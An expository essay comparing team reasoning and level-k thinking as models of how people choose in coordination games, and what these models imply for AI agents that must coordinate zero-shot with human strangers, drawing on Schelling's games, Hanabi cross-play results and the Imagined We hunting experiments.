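# Team reasoning and level-k as models of people for AI agents that coordinate with strangers

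## The problem of coordinating with a stranger

In a coordination game, players do well only if their separate choices fit together, usually by matching. Suppose two players who cannot talk to each other must each choose one of four options. Three of the options pay 10 and the fourth pays 9. If both players choose the same option, each earns its payoff. If their choices differ, both get nothing. The players can tell the options apart only by their payoffs.

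The game, which is the running example from here on, comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) describes a version with cards. Each player sees four cards with 10, 10, 10 and 9 on their fronts. The backs carry four different patterns, which the players cannot see, and the two players match only if they choose cards with the same back. Someone shuffles the cards separately for each player, so the second card from the left on one table may be the fourth on the other.

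An AI agent has this kind of problem whenever it must coordinate with a person it has never met, with no chance to talk first and no agreed convention. It must then assume something about how that person will choose, and research on human play has produced two main candidates. Team reasoning is the theory that people ask "what should we do?", work out which combination of choices is best for the group, and play their own part in it. Level-k is the theory that each person expects their partner to reason one step less far than they do, and chooses the best response to that partner. In the running example, the two theories can lead to different cards. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments designed to tell team reasoning apart from a close variant of level-k. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the level-k variant.

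### Why game theory leaves the choice open

In a pure coordination game, every match has the same payoff. For example, two people each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they name the same side. In a Hi-Lo game, some matches give both players a higher payoff than others. The smallest Hi-Lo game has two options. Each player gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. The four-card game is also a Hi-Lo game, though an awkward one, because three cards share the higher payoff.

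The standard tool for analysing games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Both players choosing Hi is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Lo, since a player who switches to Hi alone drops from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average, which is less than either player would earn if both were sure to choose Hi or both were sure to choose Lo.

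On the usual assumptions, game theorists have no simple argument for choosing Hi. A player needs a best response, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the other player will do. If *p* is the probability that the other player chooses Hi, then Hi has an expected payoff of 2*p* and Lo has one of 1 − *p*, so Hi is the best response whenever *p* is above 1/3. But *p* is hard to pin down because the other player is solving the same problem. Her choice depends on her estimate of the first player's choice, which depends on the first player's estimate of hers, and so on without end. Thom and colleagues point out that virtually everyone chooses Hi in the few experiments on such games, so this is a problem for the theory and hardly one for the players.

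Schelling traced the difficulty to a lack of interchangeability. Equilibria are interchangeable if a player can follow one while the partner follows another and the result is still an equilibrium, so it does not matter which one each player has in mind. In a matching game, players who aim for different matches get zero. Schelling called this "confusion" and thought that avoiding it often matters more than the size of the prize. Suppose two options pay 10 each and look alike. Players can only guess, and they earn 5 on average. Lowering one payoff to 9 makes little difference in money but lets the players tell the options apart, and if both aim for the larger number, they always match.

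### Labels, salience and focal points

Besides payoffs, players can find such clues in labels, which are any other features that distinguish the options, such as a name, a colour or a position. Labels are hard to remove. Schelling noticed that even printing a game as a table gives the players a left and a right, a top and a bottom, so his four-option game requires scrambling the labels separately for each player.

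When options have labels, people can use them to coordinate. Schelling gave a set of puzzles to a sample he admitted was unscientific. When respondents had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, though nothing in the payoffs favours heads. When they had to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid, 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner. Asked where they would meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose to meet at noon.

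Salience and focal points help to explain these results. Salience is the degree to which an option stands out or comes to mind first. A focal point is an option on which people's expectations converge without communication. An option can stand out without helping people meet. Houses may be the most prominent things on a map, but if there are three of them, two people who each head for a house will often miss each other. In one of Schelling's experiments, the map had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven respondents who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Salience also varies with the person. Schelling remarked that only someone with mathematical training would "naturally" go to the centre of gravity of an irregular area, and the respondents he asked about meeting in New York may have favoured Grand Central because they lived in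 New Haven, Connecticut.

### Measuring how well people match

Experimenters need a number for how well a group coordinates, and the usual one is the coordination index. It is the probability that two different people, drawn at random from the group, have made the same choice. If *N* people choose among *n* options, and *m*ᵢ of them choose option *i*, the index is

*c* = Σ *m*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

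For Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, this gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1290/1722, or about 0.75, so random pairs from his sample would have won the prize about three times in four.

With only two options, however, people who flipped coins would match half the time. The normalised index corrects for this by multiplying *c* by the number of options, *n*, which is the same as dividing it by the chance rate of 1/*n*. A value of 1 means that the group did no better than chance, and the highest possible value is *n*. For heads or tails, the normalised index is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. For the sixteen squares, the 24 people who chose the upper left corner are enough by themselves to put the raw index at 0.34 or higher. That lower bound is well below 0.75, but the normalised index is at least 5.4, a much larger improvement on chance than for heads or tails.

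Neither figure quite measures how often an agent could match a person. The index describes pairs of people, some of whom make the unpopular choice. An agent that knew the popular choice and always made it would have matched 36 of Schelling's 42 respondents, or 86%, which is more often than the respondents would have matched each other.

### Agents that practise with copies of themselves

AI researchers call this zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree or adapt beforehand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in this form in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic.

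Self-play trains an agent by having it play both sides of a game and improve by trial and error. It has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games of pure conflict the equilibria are interchangeable, so a program that finds any one of them is safe against every opponent. Coordination games lack that property, so an agent trained by self-play can fail with an unfamiliar partner. An agent trained on the four-card game with the cards in fixed positions will soon settle on one of the tens, say the leftmost, and earn 10 in every round with its own copy. A second agent, which someone else trained in the same way, may have settled on the ten beside it. The two agents then earn nothing when they play together, even though each scored perfectly in training.

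Cross-play exposes this problem by pairing an agent with a partner from a separate training run, whereas self-play pairs it with the partner it trained with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions in current use. Let *J*(*a*, *b*) be the expected score when *a* takes the first role and *b* the second. If one training run yields the pair (*a*₁, *a*₂) and another yields (*b*₁, *b*₂), the self-play score of the first run is *J*(*a*₁, *a*₂), and the cross-play score of the two runs is the average of *J*(*a*₁, *b*₂) and *J*(*b*₁, *a*₂). A large gap between average self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions from training.

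Hu and colleagues measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. Agents that used a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with new partners in cross-play. One agent would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take it to mean "play your second card".

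Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 9.15 points with a strong self-play agent, and 85% of those games ended early because the players had used up their permitted mistakes. They averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. The test was small, but it also suggests that an agent can score well in cross-play and still coordinate badly with people. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training.

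Researchers have therefore added harder tests. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes cross-play between agents trained by different methods, games with human proxies, and real-time games with people. A human proxy is a model trained on human play and used in place of people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies for Hanabi because tests with real people are expensive and hard to reproduce. But a proxy that learned from games between people reproduces the behavior of people toward one another, who may treat a machine differently.

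### What the agent assumes and what the agent does

An agent's designer must decide what the agent should assume the person will do and what rule the agent itself should follow. These questions are easy to confuse. The first calls for a model of the partner, which team reasoning and level-k can provide as theories of people. A designer can believe that people reason as a team without concluding that the agent should.

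Hu and colleagues address both questions. They note that if designers could predict people accurately, an agent could coordinate with them just by learning a best response to the prediction. Since nobody can predict people well in complex games, they ask which training rule independent designers should all adopt, given that the partner will be an agent built on the same rule. The resulting rule is for training one's own agent and includes no model of a person, so whether it suits a human partner has to be tested by experiment.

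In a matching game, an agent that is sure the person will say "heads" should say "heads" too, so predicting what the person will say and deciding what to say seem like one question. They are different questions when the prediction is uncertain, and one good reason for uncertainty is that the person may not know how a machine reasons.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found evidence of this in a guessing contest. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons the problem through to the end, everyone chooses zero. The same 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the eleven who chose zero against the models,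 six thought the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate. Both models had chosen 50.

The students always faced people first, so they may have improved with practice. The difference in averages is not statistically significant without the one session that began with the human version of this contest. The contest is also competitive, so a student who chose zero still beat two models that chose 50, whereas the same misjudgement in a matching game would have lost the student the whole payoff. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives similar evidence from a different game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could talk. The most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Nobody used it against an AI, where the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally.

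A prediction that is perfectly accurate for play between people can fail when a person plays with an AI agent, because she may not expect it to choose as a person would. Someone who would choose "heads" to match another person may suspect that a program picks at random. She then has no reason to prefer heads, and if she flips a coin, the agent has a 50% chance of matching her, whichever side it names.

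People's doubts about the agent can also make its best choice differ from the one they are most likely to make. Suppose that in the small Hi-Lo game, 60 of every 100 people suspect that the agent will play Lo, and so play Lo themselves, while the other 40 play Hi. The agent's best prediction for any one person is Lo, but it earns an average of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 by playing Lo and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 by playing Hi.

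## The case for assuming that people reason as a team

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning separately, starting in the 1990s. Both wanted to explain games in which nearly everyone finds the best choice obvious but game theorists cannot derive it. In their theory, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?"

If people reason as a team, an agent can coordinate with a stranger without estimating how many steps ahead she thinks. It can find the combination of choices that is best for the pair and play its part. But both must arrive at the same combination, so the agent needs to know how she describes the options and whether she thinks of herself and the agent as a "we".

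### Why goodwill is not enough

In the small Hi-Lo game, with payoffs of 2 and 1, each player's best choice depends on a guess about the other's. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) examines several attempts to solve this problem using only individual reasoning. For instance, a player with no idea what her partner will do might give each of her partner's options a probability of 1/2. Hi is then worth 1 on average and Lo 1/2, so she chooses Hi. But her partner can follow the same argument, predict her choice and choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the probability of 1/2 she started with.

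The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They admitted it was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

Unselfishness does not help either. The two players' payoffs in Hi-Lo are always equal, so if each player gives some weight to her partner's payoff as well as her own, the weighted average is the same as her own payoff and the game is unchanged.

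Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, show that goodwill can even create a Hi-Lo problem where there was none. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both players care only about the average of their payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to each of them, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. Their interests no longer conflict, but the game now has two equilibria, and as individual reasoners they have no argument for choosing the better one.

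### From "we" to a choice

Gold and Sugden write team reasoning out as an argument with explicit premises. A player identifies with a group, in their sense, if she thinks of it as a single agent pursuing a single aim. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player should choose her part of a combination of choices if:

1. she is a member of the group;
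2. it is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it;
3. it is common knowledge that every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible;
4. it is common knowledge that this combination gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

In Hi-Lo, the best combination for the pair is for both players to choose Hi, so a player who reasons as part of a team concludes unconditionally that she should choose Hi. With best-response reasoning, she could conclude only that she should choose Hi if the other player does.

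Common knowledge that both players identify with the pair is a strong assumption, perhaps as strong as assuming that both expect Hi, so a sceptic could object that the premises already contain the answer. But the same assumption yields a prediction in every game where one combination is best, whereas a theorist who just assumes that people expect Hi needs a new assumption for the next game. A designer needs that generality when the agent will face options it has not seen before.

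The running example, with cards worth 10, 10, 10 and 9, violates the fourth premise because it formally has three best combinations, one for each ten on which the players could match. Gold and Sugden deliberately leave aside what team reasoners do when several combinations tie. To solve the game, a team reasoner also needs an account of which cards she and her partner can pick out.

### How players describe their options

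Bacharach's variable frame theory provides that account, and his last book, *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), combines it with team reasoning. A frame is the set of concepts that a player uses to think about her options. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) gives the example of a red cube and three balls, one blue, one yellow and one red. Someone who notices only shape can choose the cube deliberately, but she can only pick a ball at random. Someone who notices both shape and colour can choose any of the four objects deliberately.

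Suppose two players must choose the same bottle from a row of five. One is the tall, slim kind used for hock, a German white wine, and the other four are ordinary claret bottles that look alike. Formally, there are five ways to match, all equally good. But a player who notices the shapes can see three plans that the pair could follow. If both choose the hock bottle, they match for certain. If both pick a claret bottle at random, they match one time in four, and if both ignore shape and pick any bottle at random, they match one time in five. Choosing the hock bottle is clearly the best plan for the pair.

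Schelling, whose work both Sugden and Bacharach drew on, described players as looking for a "rule of selection" that leads both to the same option if both follow it. A team reasoner compares rules by asking how well the pair would do if both followed each one. A rule like "take the one I like best" does badly if tastes differ, even if it is sensible for someone choosing alone.

If the five bottles also have five different colours, "the green one" describes a single bottle just as well as "the hock bottle" does. Bacharach therefore added a principle of symmetry. If a way of sorting the options produces several classes of the same size, players have no reason to favour any one of them. Each colour has one bottle, so colour doesn't single out a bottle, but shape separates the hock bottle from the other four. The principle is plausible, but Bacharach and Stahl conceded that experiments had not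 given it much support. People may well share a favourite colour, which would give them a reason to pick that bottle.

A player must also consider what her partner will notice. In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997), players who can match only by picking at random from some class of objects face a trade-off, because a smaller class gives better odds but the partner may not have noticed it. Suppose three tiles are red, which everyone notices, and two others have faint scratches, which a partner notices with probability *v*. A player who has seen the scratches matches with probability 1/3 by picking a red tile, if her partner does the same. If those who see the scratches pick a scratched tile instead, she matches with probability *v*/2, which is better only if *v* is above 2/3. Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment confirmed that people make this kind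 of trade-off.

In variable frame theory, a player cannot expect her partner to use a distinction that she has missed herself. An AI agent's more likely problem is that it notices distinctions the person has missed. It may have access to the exact coordinates of every card or the order of the options in a file, so it can always find some description that makes one ten unique. But that description doesn't help them coordinate unless the person uses it too.

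### What it is worth to pick one of several

The four-card game now has a simple solution. Suppose *n* options each pay *x* for a match, and the players cannot tell them apart. They cannot plan to choose the same one, because neither could say which one it is, so each can only pick at random. The chance that both pick any particular option is 1/*n* × 1/*n*, and there are *n* options they could match on, so they match with probability *n* × 1/*n*² = 1/*n*. Picking at random is therefore worth *x*/*n* on average to each player.

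With cards of 10, 10, 10 and 9, the plan "pick a ten" is worth 10/3, or about 3.33, because the players match only one time in three. "Choose the nine" is worth 9, because there is only one nine and both players can find it. A team reasoner therefore chooses the nine, as Bardsley and Ule (2017) also work out in *Focal points revisited*.

With cards of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, "pick a ten" has an expected payoff of 10/4 = 2.5, and "choose the one" has a payoff of 1. A team reasoner therefore picks a ten and accepts that she will miss her partner three times in four. She chooses the odd card only when its payoff is higher than *x*/*n*, where *n* is the number of identical cards and *x* is the payoff for matching on one of them. With three tens, the odd card's payoff must be above 3.33, and with four it must be above 2.5.

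Mixing the two plans does not help. If both players in the four-card game choose the nine with probability *q* and otherwise pick a ten, their expected payoff is 9*q*² + (10/3)(1 − *q*)². At *q* = 1/2 this is about 3.08, less than either plan alone would give, because the players fail to match whenever one chooses the nine and the other a ten.

Picking at random gets much worse with more players. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) proves a general version of this for a related theory, in which each player chooses the action that would be best if everyone chose it. When *r* actions tie for best and *k* players choose among them at random, their payoff can fall by a factor of up to *r* to the power *k* − 1. For three people who must all choose the same card from 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, picking a ten at random is worth 10/16, or about 0.63, on average.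 A team of three should therefore choose the 1, although a team of two should pick a ten.

These figures hold only if the players have no shared way to tell the tens apart. If both players see the cards in the same order, "the leftmost ten" identifies a single card, and two players who could rely on each other to choose it would earn 10. An agent that shares a screen with a person therefore cannot assume that the rule applies just because three payoffs are equal.

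### Whose interests the team serves

In the games so far, both players always receive the same payoff, so whatever is best for one is best for the pair. When their payoffs differ, an agent that relies on team reasoning must know what the person would count as best for "us". Gold's *Team Reasoning* describes two main views. In the first, the team maximises the average of its members' payoffs, which can mean that one member loses out for the benefit of the rest. In the second, which Sugden came to favour, people join in only for mutual advantage, so nobody takes part in a plan that leaves her worse off than she could guarantee on her own. Bacharach required only that the team prefer any outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. He hypothesised that people settle the remaining conflicts by principles of fairness such as those in John Nash's theory of bargaining.

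These views can lead to different choices. Suppose that matching on A pays the person 10 and the agent 2, matching on B pays each of them 5, and a mismatch pays nothing. A has the higher average, 6 against 5. In Nash's theory, fair bargainers maximise the product of their gains, which is 20 for A and 25 for B. An agent that maximises the average will therefore play A and fail to match a person who follows Nash's theory and plays B. It is also unclear whether a person would count a machine's payoff at all. If she thinks points mean nothing to a program, A is the obvious choice for her.

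### When a person thinks of an agent as part of "we"

Critics object that team reasoning does little to predict behavior unless we know when people use it. Gold divides the process into three steps: noticing that the players could act as a team, seeing this as relevant to the choice, and deciding to act on it. Sugden and Bacharach disagree about how people get from one step to the next.

Bacharach thought that identifying with a group happens to a player, much as a drawing may strike her as a duck or as a rabbit. He believed that some payoffs encourage this, particularly those of games where an equilibrium is worse for everyone than some other outcome, such as Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma. But in the prisoner's dilemma a player may also notice that her partner could double-cross her, which discourages her from thinking in terms of "we". On this account, matching games are favourable to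 team reasoning, since neither player can gain at the other's expense.

Bacharach also allowed for doubt about the partner. Let *ω* be the probability that a given player thinks as a member of the team. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, suppose that those who think as a team cooperate and everyone else defects. The average payoff to the pair is then 8*ω*² + 10*ω*(1 − *ω*) + 6(1 − *ω*)². This is higher than 6, the payoff from mutual defection, only if *ω* is above 1/2, so Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates above that point and defects below it. Bacharach gave no formula for *ω*, which he treated as a psychological fact that players sense when they see the game.

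In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden argues that a person can endorse the principle of acting as a team member on condition that others have endorsed it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A player therefore needs assurance about the others, which may come from a public commitment or from long experience of how people behave. For example, someone who has often seen strangers give each other directions has some reason to expect help from the next stranger.

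Their disagreement matters more when the partner is an AI agent. If Bacharach is right, the payoffs of a matching game may be enough to make a person think "we", whatever she believes about the agent. On Sugden's account, she also needs some reason to believe that the agent reasons as a member of the team. She has no history with this agent and no commitment from it, so she would have to rely on her experience of other AI systems. A designer who accepts Sugden's account should therefore be less confident that results from games between people apply to games with an AI agent.

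Philosophers have also asked whether it is rational to identify with a group. Gold and Colman think the obstacles to a proof that it is rational are "probably insuperable". Any argument that a person ought to reason as "we" must appeal to a goal, and every goal already belongs either to her or to the group. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice, but it matters much less to a designer who wants to predict people, since people can reason as a team without a proof that they should.

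### Agents that imagine a "We"

AI researchers have built agents along similar lines. In the 1990s, Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans model and work on joint goals by Hector Levesque and colleagues used logic to describe what it takes for several agents to intend something together. The closest recent counterpart to team reasoning is the "Imagined We" model, which researchers including Ning Tang, Stephanie Stacy and Tao Gao have developed since 2020. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) presents ideal cooperation as a single central agent, "We", that directs the individuals as if they were its limbs. No such agent exists, so each individual imagines its own version of "We" and tries to keep it consistent with everyone else's.

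Gong, Tang and colleagues, in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting*, tested the model in a video game. Three hunters chase one, two or four stags, which move faster than they do, so the hunters have to corner one stag together. All three earn a point when any of them touches a stag, and they cannot talk. At each moment, an Imagined We hunter goes through three steps:

1. It holds a probability for each stag being the one that "We" are after, and draws one stag according to those probabilities.
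2. It works out how all three hunters should move to catch that stag, and makes its own part of the movement.
3. It watches what all three hunters actually did and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each stag by how likely those movements would be if "We" were chasing it.

Suppose a hunter starts out thinking the team is equally likely to be chasing either of two stags, then sees movements that are three times as likely if the target is the left one. The probability it assigns to the left stag being the target rises from 1/2 to 3/4, which makes it more likely to chase that stag next. As the hunters react to each other's movements, their separate versions of "We" tend to converge on the same target.

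Gong and colleagues compared these agents with 33 students in teams of three, and with agents trained by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. With a single stag, the two kinds of agent were identical by design. As the number of stags grew, the reward-sharing agents scored steadily worse, while the Imagined We agents' scores stayed level. The students scored best with four stags.

*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025) ran a more relevant test by putting people and agents in the same team. Mixed teams with Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and players reported a similar experience of teamwork. Performance and the experience of teamwork were both worse when reward-sharing hunters replaced people. In one recorded hunt, two people and an Imagined We agent started out after different stags. The agent followed one person's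 target, switched away just as the other person joined that chase, and then returned to it.

The agent could recover from that mistake because it could see what the others did and change course. Three Imagined We hunters that start with no preference among four stags have only a 1/16 chance of all picking the same one at first, but they can adjust as the hunt continues. In the four-card game, each player chooses only once. The results are good evidence that agents can coordinate with people by reasoning about a joint goal, but they don't show how an agent should choose when it has only one move. The researchers also didn't compare the model with an agent that infers each person's target separately and joins the majority. Such an agent might do just as well without any notion of "We".

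### Descriptions that can fit almost any result

The other main objection concerns frames, the ways players describe their options to themselves. Nobody can observe these, so a theorist who knows what people chose can usually find a frame that makes that choice come out best. Bardsley and Ule discuss a game in which players try to match by naming Ford, Ferrari, Porsche or Jaguar. Ford was the most common choice in the experiments of Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, who took this as a sign of team reasoning. If players see one ordinary make and three luxury ones, naming the ordinary make is worth the full prize, while picking a luxury one at random is worth a third of it on average. But if most people had said Jaguar, a theorist could have pointed out that it is the only make named after an animal.

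An agent has to choose its description of the options before it plays, so it needs evidence of how people describe them. It could learn this from how people have played other games. In *Learning frames*, Daskalova and Vriend (2021) model players who learn by reinforcement which descriptions to use, and the model fits existing data from coordination games well. They also find signs of a trade-off between coarse and fine descriptions in learning. Zero-shot coordination depends on a separate question, which is whether descriptions learned from one set of options carry over to unfamiliar ones.

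Flexible descriptions also make it hard to tell team reasoning apart from its main rival. Suppose that a player sees the four cards as "a ten" and "the nine", and expects an unthinking partner to choose between those two descriptions at random. Choosing the nine then earns her 9/2 = 4.5 on average, while picking a ten earns half of 10/3, or about 1.67, so she chooses the nine without thinking about what "we" should do. Bardsley and Ule point out that two groups of experimenters asked people to match on a segment of a disc with one segment shaded differently, and got essentially the same behaviour, but one group interpreted it as best response to such a partner and the other as team reasoning.

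Bardsley and Ule used a game that separates the two explanations through its payoffs, without relying on descriptions. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If they match, each wins that number, and if not, each loses the larger of the two. A team reasoner names 10. A player who expects her partner to choose at random should name 2 or 3, which lose her 5.2 on average, while 10 loses her 8 on average. The most common behaviour in their experiments fitted team reasoning rather than best response to a random partner, although some of the variation between players fitted neither.

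## The case for assuming that people reason in steps about each other

Team reasoning avoids the endless chain of guesses about guesses by changing the question a player asks. Level-k keeps the individual's question, "What will she do, and what is my best response?", but ends the chain with an imaginary partner who does not think about anyone else.

Gold and Colman complained that a player who expects her partner to choose at random overlooks the partner's ability to reason. Supporters of level-k agree, but they intend the theory to describe how people actually think, and people can be wrong about each other. A designer who only wants to predict a stranger's choice does not need the stranger's reasons to be good.

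### How the levels work

The economists Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed the level-k model in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player chooses without considering her partner. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 partner, and so on. Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose every option with equal probability.

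Nagel used a contest in which players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects random guesses, which average 50, and so guesses about 33. A level-2 player guesses about 22 and a level-3 player about 15. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that real guesses cluster around these numbers. When experimenters replaced two-thirds with another fraction *p*, the clusters moved to about 50*p*, 50*p*² and 50*p*³.

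A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is a strange thing to believe about a mixed crowd. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, therefore let each player respond to a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that the share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

*f*(*k*) = exp(−*τ*) × *τ*ᵏ / *k*!

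Here *τ* (tau) is the average number of steps. Level *k* is *τ*/*k* times as common as level *k* − 1, so high levels are rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since a player must work through all the earlier steps to take another. With *τ* = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far as she does. Her belief about the share of players at a lower level *h* is

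*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

With *τ* = 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing contest she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses about 27, whereas under the level-k model she would guess 22.

The two versions differ at high levels. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player's beliefs about the others become more accurate as she reasons through more steps, whereas in level-k, reasoning through too many steps can hurt her as much as reasoning through too few. Crawford and colleagues consider the level-k result realistic.

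### Evidence that people think in steps

It is hard to tell from a single guess how someone reached it, so later experimenters gave each person many games. In one experiment described in a survey by Crawford and colleagues, 88 people played 16 two-person guessing games without learning the results. Each player had her own range of permitted guesses and aimed for her own multiple of her partner's guess. The ranges and multiples changed from game to game, so each level predicted a distinctive series of guesses. Forty-three people matched one rule's predictions to within 0.5 in at least seven games. Of these, 20 followed level 1, 12 followed level 2, three followed level 3 and eight followed the Nash equilibrium.

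It is unlikely that so many people hit those numbers by accident. But the researchers eventually left 33 of the 88 participants unclassified, mostly because those participants' guesses showed no clear pattern. Level-k describes a large part of the population well but is little help in understanding the rest.

The evidence about people's thinking is less clear than the evidence about their choices. In one experiment that Crawford and colleagues discuss, people made choices and also stated what they expected their partners to do. Most of the stated beliefs fit level-2 players, but most of the choices fit level-1 players. An agent could therefore mispredict a person's choice if it asked what she expected and assumed she would act on it. In another experiment, pairs of teammates discussed a guessing contest in writing before choosing. More than half reasoned from the idea of an unthinking player,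 and most of those assumed that this player would guess at random. *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a later work on the Poisson model, reports that response times also differ between people whose choices imply more steps and people whose choices imply fewer.

### What level-0 does

Estimates of the share of people who actually play at level-0 are often close to zero. Crawford and colleagues regard level-0 mainly as what other players imagine. It is a level-1 player's model of her partner, and a level-2 player's model of her partner's model. Level-0 still determines every prediction, because each level responds to the one below.

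Researchers usually model level-0 players in one of two ways. One is to assume that they choose uniformly at random, which is natural when the options differ only in their payoffs. The other is to assume that they favour whatever is salient, which makes sense when the options have names, colours or positions.

In the small Hi-Lo game, a level-0 player who chooses uniformly at random is enough for both step-by-step models to predict Hi at every higher level. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so she plays Hi, and so do players at all levels above her. With *τ* = 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 89% of all players choose Hi, because half of the level-0 players choose Lo. Level-k assumes there are no level-0 players, so it predicts 100%. Team reasoners also play Hi, so we can't use this game to distinguish the theories.

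The four-card game has three tens and a nine. A uniform level-0 partner chooses each card with probability 1/4, so for a level-1 player each ten is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the nine is worth 9/4 = 2.25. She therefore picks one of the three equally good tens at random.

A level-2 player expects her partner to do this, choosing each ten with probability 1/3 and never the nine. A ten is then worth 10/3, or about 3.33, and the nine is worth nothing, so she also picks a ten at random. She still picks a ten if some partners are level-0. In a cognitive hierarchy with *τ* = 1.5, a ten is worth 10 × (0.4/4 + 0.6/3) = 3 to a level-2 player, and the nine is worth 9 × 0.4/4 = 0.9.

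These players scatter over the three tens and match one time in three. More steps of reasoning don't help, because no player ever considers what would happen if both of them chose the nine. Two team reasoners would choose the nine and earn 9 every time.

But this prediction is sensitive to how level-0 players choose. Suppose that they choose the nine with probability *q* and divide the rest equally among the tens. For a level-1 player, the nine is then worth 9*q* and each ten 10(1 − *q*)/3, so the nine is better whenever *q* is above 10/37, or about 27%. If level-0 players choose uniformly, *q* is 25%. If they choose the nine even slightly more often because the odd card draws their attention, all players from level 1 upwards choose the nine, as team reasoners do. A player who imagines her partner choosing between the descriptions "a ten" and "the nine" has in effect set *q* at 50%.

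A larger payoff may also make an option salient. In one of the models that Crawford and colleagues review, level-0 players respond to both labels and payoffs, but favour payoffs. In the four-card game, such players would lean towards the tens, and players at higher levels would still scatter their choices. A designer who assumes only that people are "level-k" therefore can't yet predict which card they will choose.

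### How a slight preference becomes a focal point

If level-0 players in a pure coordination game name heads or tails with equal probability, a level-1 player has no reason to prefer either, and neither do players at higher levels. Players therefore match half the time, far less often than Schelling's respondents did.

Suppose that level-0 players name heads 55% of the time because it comes to mind first. A level-1 player wins with probability 0.55 if she names heads and 0.45 if she names tails, so she always names heads. A level-2 player is certain that her partner will name heads, so she names it too. With *τ* = 1.5, the share of players who name heads is 0.22 × 0.55 + 0.78, or about 90%, slightly above the 86% in Schelling's sample. Two level-0 players would match just over half the time, while two players from the whole population would match about 82% of the time.

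The same process works with any number of options. If the tens in the four-card game lay in the same order in front of both players, and level-0 players took the leftmost ten a little more often than any other card, players at every higher level would take it every time and earn 10. The players only need to have the same idea of what an unthinking person would do, without any sense of being a team or agreement about what makes a good rule.

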